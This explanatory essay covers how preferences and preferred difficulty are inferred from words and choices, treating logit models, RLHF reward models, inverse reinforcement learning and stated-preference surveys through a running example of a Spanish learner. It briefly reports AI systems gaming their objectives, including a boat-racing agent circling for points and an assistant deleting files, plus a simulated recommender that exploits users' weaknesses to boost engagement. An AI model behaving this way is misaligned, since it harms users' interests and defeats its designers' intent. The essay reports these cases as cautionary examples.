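# Learning What People Want, and How Hard They Want It to Be, from Their Words and Choices

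## What it means to learn a person's preferences and preferred difficulty

Preference learning is the study of how to infer what people want, mainly from what they say and do. Economists developed the idea of inferring preferences from choices, and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers adopted it because a system that serves people needs some account of what they want. A further question is whether such a system could also infer how hard a person wants a goal to be, so that pursuing it leaves them satisfied.

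Suppose Ruth tells her friends, and the AI assistant on her phone, that she wants to learn Spanish. Most nights she spends ten minutes on a vocabulary game she rarely loses. When asked what she is proudest of, she talks about the afternoon she argued with a landlord in Valencia for twenty minutes, in bad Spanish, and got her deposit back. It is not obvious what the assistant should offer her tonight. Her stated goal suggests a lesson, her habits suggest another round of the game, and her pride suggests something much harder than either.

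### Stated, revealed and considered preferences

A preference is a person's ranking of one option over another. A stated preference is one that the person reports in a survey, an interview or an instruction, as Ruth does when she says she wants to learn Spanish. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what the person chooses or does. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024), a paper on AI agents that act on a user's behalf, describes revealed preferences as the ones that "best explain" the user's behaviour. An observer can't see preferences directly, and several may explain the same behaviour. If Ruth opens the game at eleven at night, it could be because she likes easy things, because she likes anything that fits into ten minutes, or because she would rather talk to someone but nobody is awake.

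A considered preference is what Ruth would endorse after reflection and with the relevant facts. Perhaps the game teaches her nouns and almost nothing she could use with a landlord, and she has never noticed. If someone told her, she might drop it. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, discusses the similar idea of informed preferences, those a person would have if they were rational and informed. He notes that relying on these would avoid many mistakes, but that anyone trying to identify them has to apply a corrective filter to the preferences they observe, and somebody has to choose the filter. The filter would also miss some harmful preferences because, as Gabriel takes from Hume, a person can know all the facts, reason well about means, and still want something that harms them.

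There is a decent case that, of the three, an assistant should serve a person's words. People may not want an AI to copy their own conduct if they think it could do better, a policy that *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* sums up as "do as I say, not as I do". Ruth probably did not install an assistant to repeat what she already does in the evenings. But the same paper also raises the objection that people's beliefs about what they prefer are sometimes unreliable. Ruth, for example, may just enjoy being someone who is learning Spanish.

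Choices have the advantage that people give something up to make them, but they also have faults. Gabriel lists ignorance and addiction among the reasons people choose what harms them, and adds that people who have had few opportunities often scale down their wants to match. If Ruth could never afford lessons, she may have stopped wanting them. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives the example of a person who clicks on a link without benefiting from it. Nonetheless, IEAI (2026), a research institute for AI ethics in Munich, observes that most AI systems in wide use rest on the assumption that behaviour in line with people's preferences will also be in line with their values.

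A deeper worry is that the ranking may not already exist for an observer to find. People form preferences partly by interacting with things, including the systems trying to learn those preferences, which is the central claim of *Constructive Alignment* (2026). A year of the vocabulary game may have taught Ruth to want short rounds and a cheerful noise at the end. A system judged by whether it gives her what she currently asks for would then score well because it had changed what she asks for.

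It seems more workable to treat both words and choices as evidence of a person's considered preference, each with its own errors, than to treat either as authoritative.

### Utility, reward and choice models

A system needs numbers to calculate with preferences. Utility is a number given to each option so that preferred options get higher numbers. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trace the justification for using utility to a family of mathematical results, the best known by von Neumann and Morgenstern in 1944. These results show that a utility function can represent any ranking that obeys certain consistency rules.

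Suppose Ruth ranks a real conversation above the game and the game above a grammar book. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 fit that ranking, and so do 100, 2 and 1, but they imply different choices under risk. Suppose she can have either the game for certain or a coin toss between the conversation and the grammar book. With the first set of numbers, the toss is worth 2 on average, the same as the game, so she should have no preference. With the second, it is worth 50.5, so she should take the toss. The risks someone will accept therefore show how strongly they prefer one thing to another. This applies to preferred difficulty too, because choosing a hard goal partly means accepting a chance of failing.

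A reward function applies the same idea to a system that acts over time. It gives each situation or action a score, and the system adds up the scores as it goes. The usual reward functions depend only on the present situation and action, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that they cannot express preferences about how events unfold. For example, a score based only on Ruth having her deposit back would be the same whether she argued for it herself or the assistant rang the landlord. Designers can avoid this problem with a reward that also depends on what has already happened, but they have to know that how she got the deposit back matters to her.

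Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that one number can always represent what a person wants, since people hold values that they have never weighed against each other. Ruth may have no ranking between fluent Spanish and evenings with her children.

The last piece is a choice model, a formula that turns utilities into the probability of each choice, allowing for error. Suppose Ruth opens the game on nine nights and the grammar book on the tenth. A choice model can treat the tenth night as a slip, or as a sign that the two options were close in utility, while a theory on which people always take their favourite option can't easily explain it.

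Random error does not explain a habit, though. Ruth may be too tired at eleven for anything but the game. If so, tiredness affects her choice the same way every night, and an observer who expects only random errors will conclude that she likes the game best. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticize the standard models in general on these grounds, arguing that people depart from their best choice in systematic ways that random noise does not account for.

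### Difficulty and effort

Difficulty is the chance that a given person fails at a task, and it depends on the task and on the person's skill. Effort is the mental or physical work the person puts in. Everyday speech uses "hard" for both because they often go together, but a task can easily be high in one and low in the other. A lottery is hard to win but takes no effort beyond buying a ticket. Copying out a phone book takes a lot of effort, though hardly anyone who keeps at it fails.

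In *On Being Difficult* (2019), the philosopher Hasko von Kriegstein defends this distinction against Gwen Bradford, who holds that an activity is difficult to the degree that it requires intense effort. One of his examples is carrying your own furniture downstairs, which is exhausting, though most people manage it. In another, a dying boy asks his father to chop down a tree and build a bonfire, and asks his mother to hit two home runs in her weekend softball game. The father's task takes far more work, but the mother, who would be playing anyway, is much more likely to fail.

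Bradford answers the lottery example by saying that people who call winning "difficult" really mean that it is improbable. Von Kriegstein replies that one could equally say that people who call a heavy bag of groceries "difficult" really mean that it takes effort, and neither remark shows which use of the word is proper. He accepts that there is more than one kind of difficulty. It is simpler to use "difficulty" for the chance of failure and "effort" for the other kind, as long as this is understood to be only a choice of terms.

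Skilled performance is stronger evidence that effort and the risk of failure are different, because it doesn't rely on odd cases like lotteries. A very good violinist puts full effort into both an extremely hard piece and a slightly easier one, but is more likely to make a mistake on the harder piece. Effort can also be counterproductive. *Difficulty, effort, and ability* (Dunkle, 2025) describes a woman who tries to meditate by forcing distractions out of her mind and gets further from her goal the more she tries.

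Von Kriegstein measures difficulty by the chance that an adult of average abilities would fail, because he wants to explain why a virtuoso's effortless performance still counts as an achievement. But someone choosing Ruth's next exercise needs to know Ruth's chance of failing. The argument with the landlord would have been hopeless for her in her first month and would be easy for a native speaker. As her Spanish improves, the same conversation gets easier for her.

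Trying harder often lowers the chance of failing, so a measure of difficulty has to assume some level of effort, most naturally the effort the person would ordinarily make. Some philosophers would rather build effort into difficulty directly. For physical tasks, Massin (2024), in *The nature and difficulty of physical efforts*, takes difficulty to depend on how intense the effort is relative to what the person is capable of, and Dunkle reconstructs this as a ratio. By this measure, carrying firewood home one log at a time is easier than carrying the whole pile at once, because each trip uses a smaller share of one's strength, even though the trips may take more effort in total. Hack, Halperin and Wolff (2026), in *A Hitchhiker’s Guide to Physical and Cognitive Effort*, imagine a cyclist who can average 300 watts for an hour and needs 270 to win a race. She will be riding at 90% of her capacity,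 yet on a normal day she might be quite likely to succeed. How close a task takes someone to their limit is therefore different from how likely they are to fail at it, and a person could care about either.

Effort is also hard to observe. Researchers have not agreed on a definition of effort or on a single marker of it, according to Hack and colleagues, who group the main accounts into those that equate effort with force exerted, with resources used up, or with whatever connects a person's capacity and a task's demands to the resulting performance. They warn that performance does not always reflect effort. If Ruth takes forty seconds over a sentence, an assistant cannot tell from the time alone whether she was struggling or doing something else.

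### The difficulty a person chooses, asks for and is most satisfied by

Effort isn't only a drawback, so the best difficulty isn't always none. *More Effort, Less Fatigue*, a paper on interest and mental effort, gives the examples of crosswords and Sudoku, which people do without being paid.

Satisfaction is how content a person later reports being with having pursued a goal. Preferred difficulty is the difficulty that would satisfy them most. It may differ from both the difficulty they choose and the difficulty they request. Ruth chooses the vocabulary game, and she might ask for "something challenging, please" on a Sunday morning and "nothing too hard" on a Tuesday night. Her choices and requests are on record, but her preferred difficulty has to be inferred, because it depends mostly on how satisfied she would have been with exercises she didn't do, and she can't rate a harder exercise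 she skipped.

Pride is a poor guide to the difficulty a person prefers, because it reflects their successes and leaves out their failures. Suppose Ruth fails at the game 5% of the time, and rates her satisfaction 4 out of 10 when she succeeds and 3 when she fails. Her average is 3.95. If she fails at a hard conversation half the time, with ratings of 9 and 2, her average is 5.5. If she fails to follow a courtroom hearing 90% of the time, with ratings of 10 and 1, her average is 1.9. The hearing would give her the proudest moment, but it would be the worst of the three to give her regularly. Ruth also remembers the landlord partly because she won, and she may have forgotten the call to the electricity company that she gave up after two minutes.

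Two activities with the same chance of failure may not be equally satisfying either. Winning the lottery is about as difficult as anything gets, but as von Kriegstein says, the winners have achieved nothing, because the success is not properly theirs. The same must be true of failures. An app could make Ruth fail half the time by rejecting correct answers at random, but it would be a poor replacement for the landlord. Preferred difficulty makes sense only where success or failure depends on what the person does.

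The difficulty a person would enjoy most can differ from the one they would choose on reflection. A nurse who starts work on a Spanish-speaking ward next month may know that she would enjoy a slower, harder course more, and still want the quick one after thinking it over. People want other things from their goals besides satisfaction, and they are entitled to give up satisfaction to get them.

### Why instructions are not enough

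People tell an assistant too little for it to avoid all this by doing what it is told. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published description of how its models should behave, includes the case of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. Gabriel gives the example of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got what he asked for. Gabriel's modern equivalent is a program trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game, which went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

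In each of these cases the person would object immediately. People also leave out how difficult they want a task to be, and a wrong guess about that is harder to notice. When Ruth types "help me write to my landlord in Spanish", she does not say whether she wants a finished letter or wants to write one herself. A finished letter satisfies the instruction. But if she was looking forward to the struggle, the assistant has removed the part she valued, and she may not complain, because the letter is good.

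A reader's comment on *Would we even want AI to solve all our problems*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes problems that people tackle for the sake of the solution from problems that they tackle for the sake of the problem. The commenter puts cancer in the first group, because no sane person would refuse to press a button that ended it, even if medical researchers lost interesting work. Another commenter proposes that a very powerful AI should think like a game developer and predict the difficulty each person wants. The distinction matters for ordinary requests too, since Ruth wants to work on her letter for its own sake, while a tenant who is about to be evicted needs the same letter for its result, and the two may word their requests identically.

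### From evidence to prediction

The assistant has to infer what Ruth wants from what she says, what she chooses, and how she rates things afterwards. It models how her wants would produce that evidence, given her skill, her tiredness, the options in front of her and her tendency to make mistakes. It then works out which wants would make the evidence most likely, and uses them to predict how she would respond to something new.

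Most of the disagreement is about the model of how she chooses. Ruth's nightly game is evidence that she prefers easy tasks if we assume she picks freely among options she knows about, but it is very weak evidence if the game sends her a reminder at eleven and nothing else does. More nights of the same data won't distinguish the two explanations, though silencing the reminder for a week might.

Learning Ruth's preferences also requires predicting which evenings she would be glad to have had. A model fitted to her choices could predict every choice correctly and still be wrong about this, and a company that checks it only against the next day's clicks would not notice. To find out whether the model is right, someone has to let her try the harder conversation, on bad days as well as good ones, and ask her about it afterwards.

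## Inferring preferences from choices

Anyone who infers preferences from choices has to assume something about how people's preferences lead to their choices. The oldest method assumes that people never make mistakes. Later methods allow for random mistakes, and for people who put up with something now to get something better later. A weaker assumption covers more real behaviour but also leaves more ways to explain each choice.

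### Choices without mistakes

The economist Paul Samuelson introduced revealed preference theory in 1938 to study consumers without relying on reports of their feelings. If someone buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another, an economist using the theory concludes that they prefer the first. This inference assumes that people always buy their favourite basket among those they can afford, that their tastes stay the same, and that they would rather have more than less.

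Two months of shopping can be enough to disprove these assumptions. Suppose Ruth sets aside €40 a month for Spanish tutoring and cinema tickets. In March an hour of tutoring costs €10 and a ticket €5, and she buys three hours and two tickets. In April the prices swap, and she buys two hours and three tickets. She spends the full €40 each time. But the April basket would have cost only €35 in March, and the March basket only €35 in April, so each month she passed over a cheaper basket that she chose in the other month. No utility function can fit both months, because it would have to give the March basket both a higher and a lower number than the April one.

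Samuelson's rule against such reversals is the weak axiom of revealed preference. With more months of data, a reversal can involve a longer loop, where someone picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. In 1982, Hal Varian stated the general rule in a form that a computer can check easily. If a chain of choices ranks basket A above basket B, then on the day the person bought B, A must have cost at least as much as they spent.

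Sydney Afriat had already proved in 1967 that if a finite set of purchases contains no such loop, some utility function fits all of them. His method looks for a utility u for each basket and a positive number λ for each month, roughly the value of an extra euro that month. For every pair of months i and j, these have to satisfy

u_j ≤ u_i + λ_i × (cost of basket j at month i's prices − amount spent in month i).

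For Ruth, the bracket is €35 − €40 = −€5 in both directions. The utility of the April basket must therefore be at least 5λ below that of the March basket, and the utility of the March basket must also be below that of the April basket, so no utility numbers can satisfy both conditions.

Passing the test is weak evidence that someone chooses well. If Ruth's budget grew every month while prices stayed the same, she would pass whatever she bought, as long as she spent all the money. Someone can also fail the test without choosing badly. Ruth bought more tutoring when it was expensive, perhaps because she takes a high price as a sign of a good tutor.

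Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, accept revealed preference as an often reasonable approximation, but point out that failing at an achievable goal does not mean someone wanted to fail. This matters a lot for preferred difficulty. When Ruth gave up on her call to the electricity company, it did not mean she preferred to leave the bill unexplained.

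### Choices with random mistakes

The standard choice model lets people pick the worse option sometimes, and more often when the two options are close:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(u_A − u_B)))

Here u_A and u_B are the utilities of the options, and b measures how reliably the person picks the better one. If b is zero, they choose at random, and if b is very large, they almost always choose the better option. With b = 1, they choose it 73% of the time when the utility gap is 1, 88% when it is 2, and 95% when it is 3. Economists call this the logit model. Statisticians call the version for pairs the Bradley-Terry model, after a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry.

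An observer can estimate utilities by using the formula in reverse, working from choices to utilities. If Ruth opens the vocabulary game rather than the grammar book on nine nights out of ten, the odds are 9 to 1, so b times the utility gap must equal the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2. If she chooses a conversation over the game three times out of four, the odds are 3 to 1, and b times that gap is about 1.1. The gaps add up, so b times the gap between the conversation and the grammar book should be about 3.3, and she should choose the conversation 27 times out of 28. The observer can check this prediction against her choices, and if she picks the grammar book a third of the time, some part of the model is wrong.

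This calculation gives only the product of b and the gap. A value of 2.2 could mean a gap of 2.2 with b = 1, or a gap of 0.22 with b = 10. Someone with a mild preference who chooses carefully can therefore look the same as someone with a strong preference who chooses carelessly. The usual solution is to set b to 1, which measures utility in units of the person's own inconsistency. This is fine for predicting Ruth's next choice in similar conditions. But if she picks the conversation nine times out of ten on Sundays and only six times out of ten late on weekdays, she may want it less on weekdays or may just be choosing less carefully, and the formula gives the same answer in both cases.

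### Reward models

A reward model is a neural network that scores the outputs of an AI system. Developers usually train it on comparisons in which a person reads a request and picks one of two responses. They put the network's scores into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of the utilities and adjust the network until the formula gives a high probability to the choices people made. The penalty for each comparison is minus the logarithm of that probability, so it is 0.31 if the network scores the chosen response one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it one point lower. The formula no longer needs b, because training can adjust the scale of the scores instead. The developers then train a language model to produce responses that score well. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

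Unlike a simple table of utilities, the network can score responses that nobody has compared. The drawback is that one network usually represents many people. Suppose half of them choose the shorter of two answers 90% of the time and the other half choose the longer one 90% of the time. Together they choose each answer half the time, so the network learns a gap of zero, as if nobody cared about length.

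Developers no longer need comparisons for every task. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert separates tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics, from tasks with no right answer, such as choosing the better poem or the kinder tone. Developers use preferences mainly for the second kind. In some areas they can also build the comparison pairs automatically, for instance by preferring a response that obeyed a formatting instruction to one that did not. Demand for human comparisons is still considerable. Lambert reports that Arena, a company that began with a public leaderboard based on them, reached about $100 million in annualised revenue in 2026.

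Some interfaces let people rate how much better one response is than another. Anthropic's early work on its Claude models used an eight-point scale. But according to Lambert, almost everyone reduces these ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" for training, which discards the reported strength of the preference. The network can recover some of that strength from how often people disagree, though disagreement may also mean that people were tired or wanted different things.

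Lambert also doubts that these comparisons satisfy the consistency rules that justify using a single number. People's preferences shift while they are labelling and depend on how the interface frames the question. When the responses are complex, people may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Lambert calls a reward model's accuracy at predicting comparisons "a proxy for a proxy", and high accuracy doesn't guarantee that the reward model will produce a good language model.

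### Inferring a reward function from behaviour over time

A comparison is a single decision, whereas Ruth's choices on different evenings affect one another. She may open a grammar book on Tuesday because she wants to follow a conversation on Saturday, but a model that used only Tuesday's choice would infer that she likes grammar.

In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer tries to infer a reward function from behaviour of this kind. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out algorithms for it in 2000. The observer starts out knowing the situations a person can be in, the actions available in each, the likely results of each action, and how much less a reward counts for each step it lies in the future (the discount rate). The observer also knows what the person does in each situation (the person's policy), and looks for a reward function under which that policy would be best.

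A reward function that is zero in every situation fits any behavior, because no policy is then better than any other and whatever the person does is optimal. It is therefore useless for inferring preferences. Early methods avoided this answer by looking for the reward function under which the observed policy beat the alternatives by the widest margin.

In 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues allowed for mistakes with a model in which the probability of a whole course of action rises exponentially with its total reward. A closely related model, Boltzmann rationality, applies the same idea to each action, making its probability proportional to exp(βQ). Here Q is the reward the action brings now plus the most the person could expect to get afterwards, and β has the same role as b. With two actions, this is the logit model with future consequences included.

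In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a game in which a person knows that a machine is observing them. Both try to maximise the person's reward function, but only the person knows what it is. This gives the person a reason to teach and the machine a reason to watch or ask before it acts. For example, Ruth might slowly write a bad first draft of her letter to the landlord so that the assistant can see which parts she wants to struggle with. However, the method assumes that Ruth knows her own reward function, and she may be wrong about it.

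Lambert finds inverse reinforcement learning "oddly absent" from how developers train language models. Cost is probably part of the reason. A company can buy comparisons in bulk, but to infer Ruth's preferences from how she spends her evenings, it would have to know what else she could have done.

### One behaviour, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann show that there is a more basic obstacle. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, where the planner is whatever turns wants into behaviour, including all the person's biases. An explanation is any pair of p and R that produces the behaviour observed. Suppose Ruth plays the vocabulary game every night. At least these explanations fit:

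- She likes the game better than anything else on offer, and she is good at getting what she likes.
- She dislikes the game more than anything else on offer, and she reliably picks the worst option.
- She doesn't care about anything, and she plays the game regardless.

The explanation in which she picks the worst option comes from flipping the signs of both the planner and the reward function. Any planner p has an opposite, −p, which does with each reward function what p would do with its negative. Then −p applied to −R gives exactly the same behaviour as p applied to R. The explanation in which she doesn't care uses a planner that always outputs the game, whatever the reward function. Since that planner fits every reward function, even one that rewards only stamps, her behaviour alone cannot rule any of them out.

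Watching Ruth for longer does not help, because the rational Ruth and her opposite do the same thing in every possible situation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what she would do in all of them. If the observer assumes nothing about the planner, then whatever a machine does on Ruth's behalf, it does at least half as badly as possible under some reward function consistent with her behaviour.

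The natural reply is that some of these explanations are ridiculous and that a sensible observer would choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out its planner and reward function. Their argument goes as follows:

1. Anyone who has an explanation can get the behaviour by running the planner on the reward function. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself.
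2. The indifferent Ruth is that program with an instruction to ignore the reward. She is therefore close to the simplest explanation there could be.
3. To turn the true explanation into its opposite, a programmer only has to add two minus signs. The two are almost equally long, so simplicity can't decide between them.

All of this assumes a reasonable programming language, since somebody could invent one that gives the true explanation a one-character name. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation is much longer than the ridiculous ones, because a realistic planner has to include a lot of detail about human error. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that people from different cultures disagree about what counts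 as irrational, and that even one person's answers can change when someone reorders the questions. Even if the conjecture is false, the problem of the minus signs remains, because a short true explanation has an equally short opposite.

One of their examples is less far-fetched than a person who always does the worst thing. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds one particular pair of cards. Bob has been betting very confidently, but she calls. She may want his money and have worked out that he is unlikely to have those cards. Or she may be attracted to him, want him to win a big pot, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he will. Calling is sensible in both cases, even though her reward in one is exactly the negative of her reward in the other.

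Most people would want to see how Alice plays when she already knows Bob's cards. That would probably settle the question, but only because they assume she is trying to get what she wants. Nobody doubts this of Alice, so the extreme version of the problem matters little in practice. Milder versions are harder to dismiss. Ruth may love easy games, or she may long for conversation but be exhausted by eleven. These are also two pairs of planner and reward function that produce the same behaviour, and here common sense isn't enough to tell which is right.

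### Narrowing the explanations down

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the task is hopeless. People judge each other's wants all the time and often agree, so they must share some assumptions beyond simplicity, which a machine could also use. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions because they define what counts as a mistake, which no observation can establish. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give the example that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Another is that moral values should take priority over matters of taste.

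Some researchers model specific errors that people make. Owain Evans and colleagues, for example, inferred people's preferences together with their tendency to plan only a short way ahead or to give too much weight to immediate rewards. One could treat Ruth's tiredness similarly, by counting her late-night choices as less reliable than her Sunday ones. But somebody has to decide that Ruth judges better when she is rested. Other models avoid that decision by giving one person several conflicting wants. Gorman and Armstrong think that listing all such assumptions by hand would be prohibitively complex.

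They also argue that letting a machine learn people's errors is dangerous because it can then exploit them. They simulated a system that recommends one video a day out of a thousand. Each video has some features that match what a user enjoys and others, such as cliffhangers, that work on the user's weaknesses. Both make the user more likely to watch to the end. A system that knew everything about its users got them to finish the video 77% of the time, compared with 46% for one that always chose the video they would most enjoy. But users' enjoyment averaged about −2.4 with the first system and +3 with the second, where zero is the value of doing something else with the time. These figures come from a formula in which weaknesses affect watching but not enjoyment, so they are weak evidence about real websites. The simulation still shows that a system can become very good at predicting people's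 choices and getting them to choose what it recommends, while leaving them worse off than if they had never used it.

Other kinds of evidence can help to separate wants from mistakes. Gorman and Armstrong describe a study that compared clicks on links with people's ratings and found "negative engagement", in which users clicked more because they could not find what they were looking for. These users would have seemed enthusiastic from their clicks alone. Giving a rating is also behaviour, and someone who always acted against their own preferences would give misleading ratings too. Ratings therefore help only if we assume that people mostly mean what they say, but this is a much weaker assumption than that they mostly do what is best for them.

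A more cautious approach, called partial identification, is to keep every reward function that fits the data and rely only on what they have in common. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) note that several reward functions often fit equally well even when the data are unlimited. They work out which differences between reward functions each type of data cannot resolve, and which of those differences matter for a given use.

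Some of the remaining differences are harmless. Suppose one reward function gives Ruth five points whenever she opens the app and takes them away when she closes it. If we ignore discounting, every evening has the same total as before, so the points can't affect what she should do. Other differences matter. If Ruth always picked her favourite activity, her choices would never show how she ranked the rest, and the assistant would need that ranking on a night when the favourite was unavailable.

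Partial identification still requires assumptions about error. The observer has to rule out the opposite Ruth first, because otherwise the reward functions left on the list have nothing useful in common.

### When the choice model is slightly wrong

Any choice model will be wrong in places. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out mathematically how wrong it can be before the inferred reward function becomes unreliable, assuming unlimited data. If the observer assumes that people always act optimally, any error in that assumption can make the inferred reward function unreliable. If the observer instead uses the Boltzmann model, they can still work out what would be best for a person who chooses the best action more often than any other single action, even if the person's mistakes do not follow the Boltzmann formula at all.

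This is reassuring about random slips, but it does not cover Ruth's tiredness. The condition fails if she plays the game most nights when she would be better off having a conversation. The guarantee also covers only which policy is best. If the observer wants the full ranking of policies, the Boltzmann model can be wrong only in its value of β. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) repeats this conclusion.

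Both models give wrong estimates of preferences when their discount rate is wrong. Suppose an evening of studying grammar lowers Ruth's utility by 1 unit and would improve a conversation four days later by V units. If the observer assumes that each day's delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9, studying is worthwhile when V is above about 1.5. Ruth skips it, so the observer concludes that V is lower than that. But if Ruth is less patient and her true multiplier is 0.7, she would skip studying even if V were 4, and the observer would have mistaken her impatience for not caring much about the conversation.

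That error in the discount rate was large. In 2022, Skalse and Abate presumed that a small one would do only a little damage, but in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they found that this is not guaranteed. They measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies the same way, to 1. However small the error in the discount rate, the inferred reward function may be about 0.5 from the true one, which makes the two almost unrelated. The same is true of small errors about what a person's actions lead to. They also cite earlier work by Rachel Freedman and colleagues, who found that mistakes about which options a person had can be catastrophic. An assistant would make that mistake if it believed Ruth could have phoned a friend at eleven, when all her friends were asleep.

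Small errors in recording behaviour can also reverse an inferred ranking. If Ruth chooses the conversation over the game 51% of the time, a slight miscount could turn this into 49%. The distance measure counts that as a complete reversal because it ignores how strong a preference is. The mistake hardly matters if Ruth barely cares which she gets, but it could harm her a great deal if she cares a lot and chooses carelessly. The observer can't tell which is the case, because her choices show only the product of b and the utility gap.

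These worst-case results show that some reward functions would badly mislead the observer, but not how common such cases are among real people. Skalse and Abate suggest that observers could avoid some of these cases by considering a narrower range of reward functions, as long as it includes the true one. They also recommend checking inferred rewards carefully and combining behaviour with other sources of data.

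### Making people's answers fit the model

Another approach is to keep the choice model and try to get people to answer the way it assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with a simple driving game. A vehicle loses a point for every move and gains a point for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. The researchers taught participants these rules, showed them pairs of short paths, and asked which was better.

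They compared two models of how people judge a path. In the partial return model, people add up the points collected along the path. In the regret model, people judge how far the path departs from the best possible play. Suppose one path takes three moves, picks up a coin, and stops four moves from the destination, while another takes three moves, picks up nothing, and stops two moves away. The first has the higher score, −2 against −3. But the second can still finish with 45 points and the first with 44, so the second is better under the regret model.

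In one experiment, the researchers displayed each path's partial return or regret next to it, with about 40 people in each group. Displaying these values requires already knowing the reward function, so the experiment could only test whether influence was possible. In another, they trained people to calculate one of the two quantities, and a follow-up used the same training but tested people on a different game. Finally, they changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while the others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?". These later experiments had nine or ten people per group. The table gives the percentage of choices that matched each model when the model allowed for no random error.

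| What the researchers changed | Target model | Control group | Influenced group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the quantity | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Displayed the quantity | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Trained people, same game | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Trained people, same game | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Trained people, different game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Trained people, different game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
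| Changed the question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Changed the question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Displaying the quantities and training people for the same game both had clear effects. Training for regret did not carry over to a new game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to fatigue, since those participants found it harder to focus. But the control groups in the later experiments already matched regret fairly well, so there was less room for improvement. Changing the question had a clear effect only for partial return. In another version of the game, which included chance, the researchers reused the question about decision-making and added a new one, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", meant for a third model. Neither question significantly moved people towards the model it was meant for, and the new one moved them towards regret.

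To test whether the influenced answers led to better reward functions, the researchers fitted a reward function to each set of answers and checked how well a vehicle following it would play. In most cases, reward functions learned from the influenced answers led to good play more often than those learned from the control answers. The researchers conclude that all the training had this benefit, but in the original game the algorithm learned worse reward functions from the answers of people trained on partial return than from those of the control group. The significance tests should also be read with caution because they treat each choice as a separate piece of data, though in the later experiments the hundreds of choices in each group came from only nine or ten people.

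The trained answers may also not have fully reflected the participants' own views. On a seven-point scale, people trained for regret rated their agreement with the rule they had learned at 6.3. People trained for partial return rated their agreement with their rule at only 4.2, even though they mostly followed it. Their answers had become easier to interpret partly because they were applying a rule they only somewhat agreed with.

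This did not matter much in the experiment, because the researchers had supplied the reward function and could check the results against it, but nobody can do that for Ruth. An app that asked her which exercise had the better immediate outcome might get more consistent answers than one that asked which she preferred. But it would probably learn which exercises gave her the highest scores, and so favor the vocabulary game again.

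## Inferring preferences from what people say

Ruth can tell an assistant things it could never learn from watching her evenings. She can say whether she would enjoy a weekly conversation class, even though her town doesn't have one. She can explain that she plays the vocabulary game because it fits into ten minutes. She can also say that she will never speak Spanish in front of her colleagues, whereas someone watching her would only know that she hadn't done it yet.

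Most methods for learning from such answers reuse the logit model and treat an answer as a choice with some random error in it.

### Asking what people would pay

Contingent valuation is a survey method for putting a price on things people can't buy, such as a cleaner beach. Researchers describe a change and ask people what they would pay for it. MARBEFES (2026), a European research project on marine life, advises researchers to start by specifying what exists now, what would change, and whose values they want to estimate.

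Suppose Ruth's council is considering a weekly Spanish evening at the library. It describes the evening to several hundred residents, picks a price at random for each of them, and asks whether they would pay it. If 80% say yes at €5, 50% at €10 and 20% at €15, the answers fit a logit model in which each euro lowers utility by 0.28 and the typical resident values the evening at €10. The council has learned something about its residents as a group, but very little about Ruth, because she answered only one question.

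Answers depend heavily on the description. If the council doesn't mention that the group will have thirty people, Ruth may put a price on a quiet chat with four. Answers can also depend on whether questions about attitudes come before or after any mention of money. People often promise more than they would really pay, an error known as hypothetical bias. *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies* (Johnston, Boyle and colleagues, 2017) gives recommendations for designing such surveys and separates the practices that research supports from those that remain uncertain.

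### Choosing between imaginary bundles

Contingent valuation puts a price on the evening as a whole. In a discrete choice experiment, people choose between evenings that differ in attributes such as price, travel time and group size, and researchers can estimate a weight for each attribute from those choices.

Suppose researchers ask learners to choose between pairs of imaginary Spanish classes. When two classes are equally far away, people choose the one that is €5 cheaper 73% of the time. When two classes cost the same, people choose the one that is 20 minutes nearer 73% of the time. In the logit model with b set to 1, 73% corresponds to a utility gap of 1. Each euro therefore costs 1/5 = 0.2 units of utility, and each minute of travel costs 1/20 = 0.05:

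utility = −0.2 × price in euros − 0.05 × minutes of travel

An hour of travel lowers utility by 60 × 0.05 = 3 units, the same as paying €15. These people would therefore pay about €15 to save an hour.

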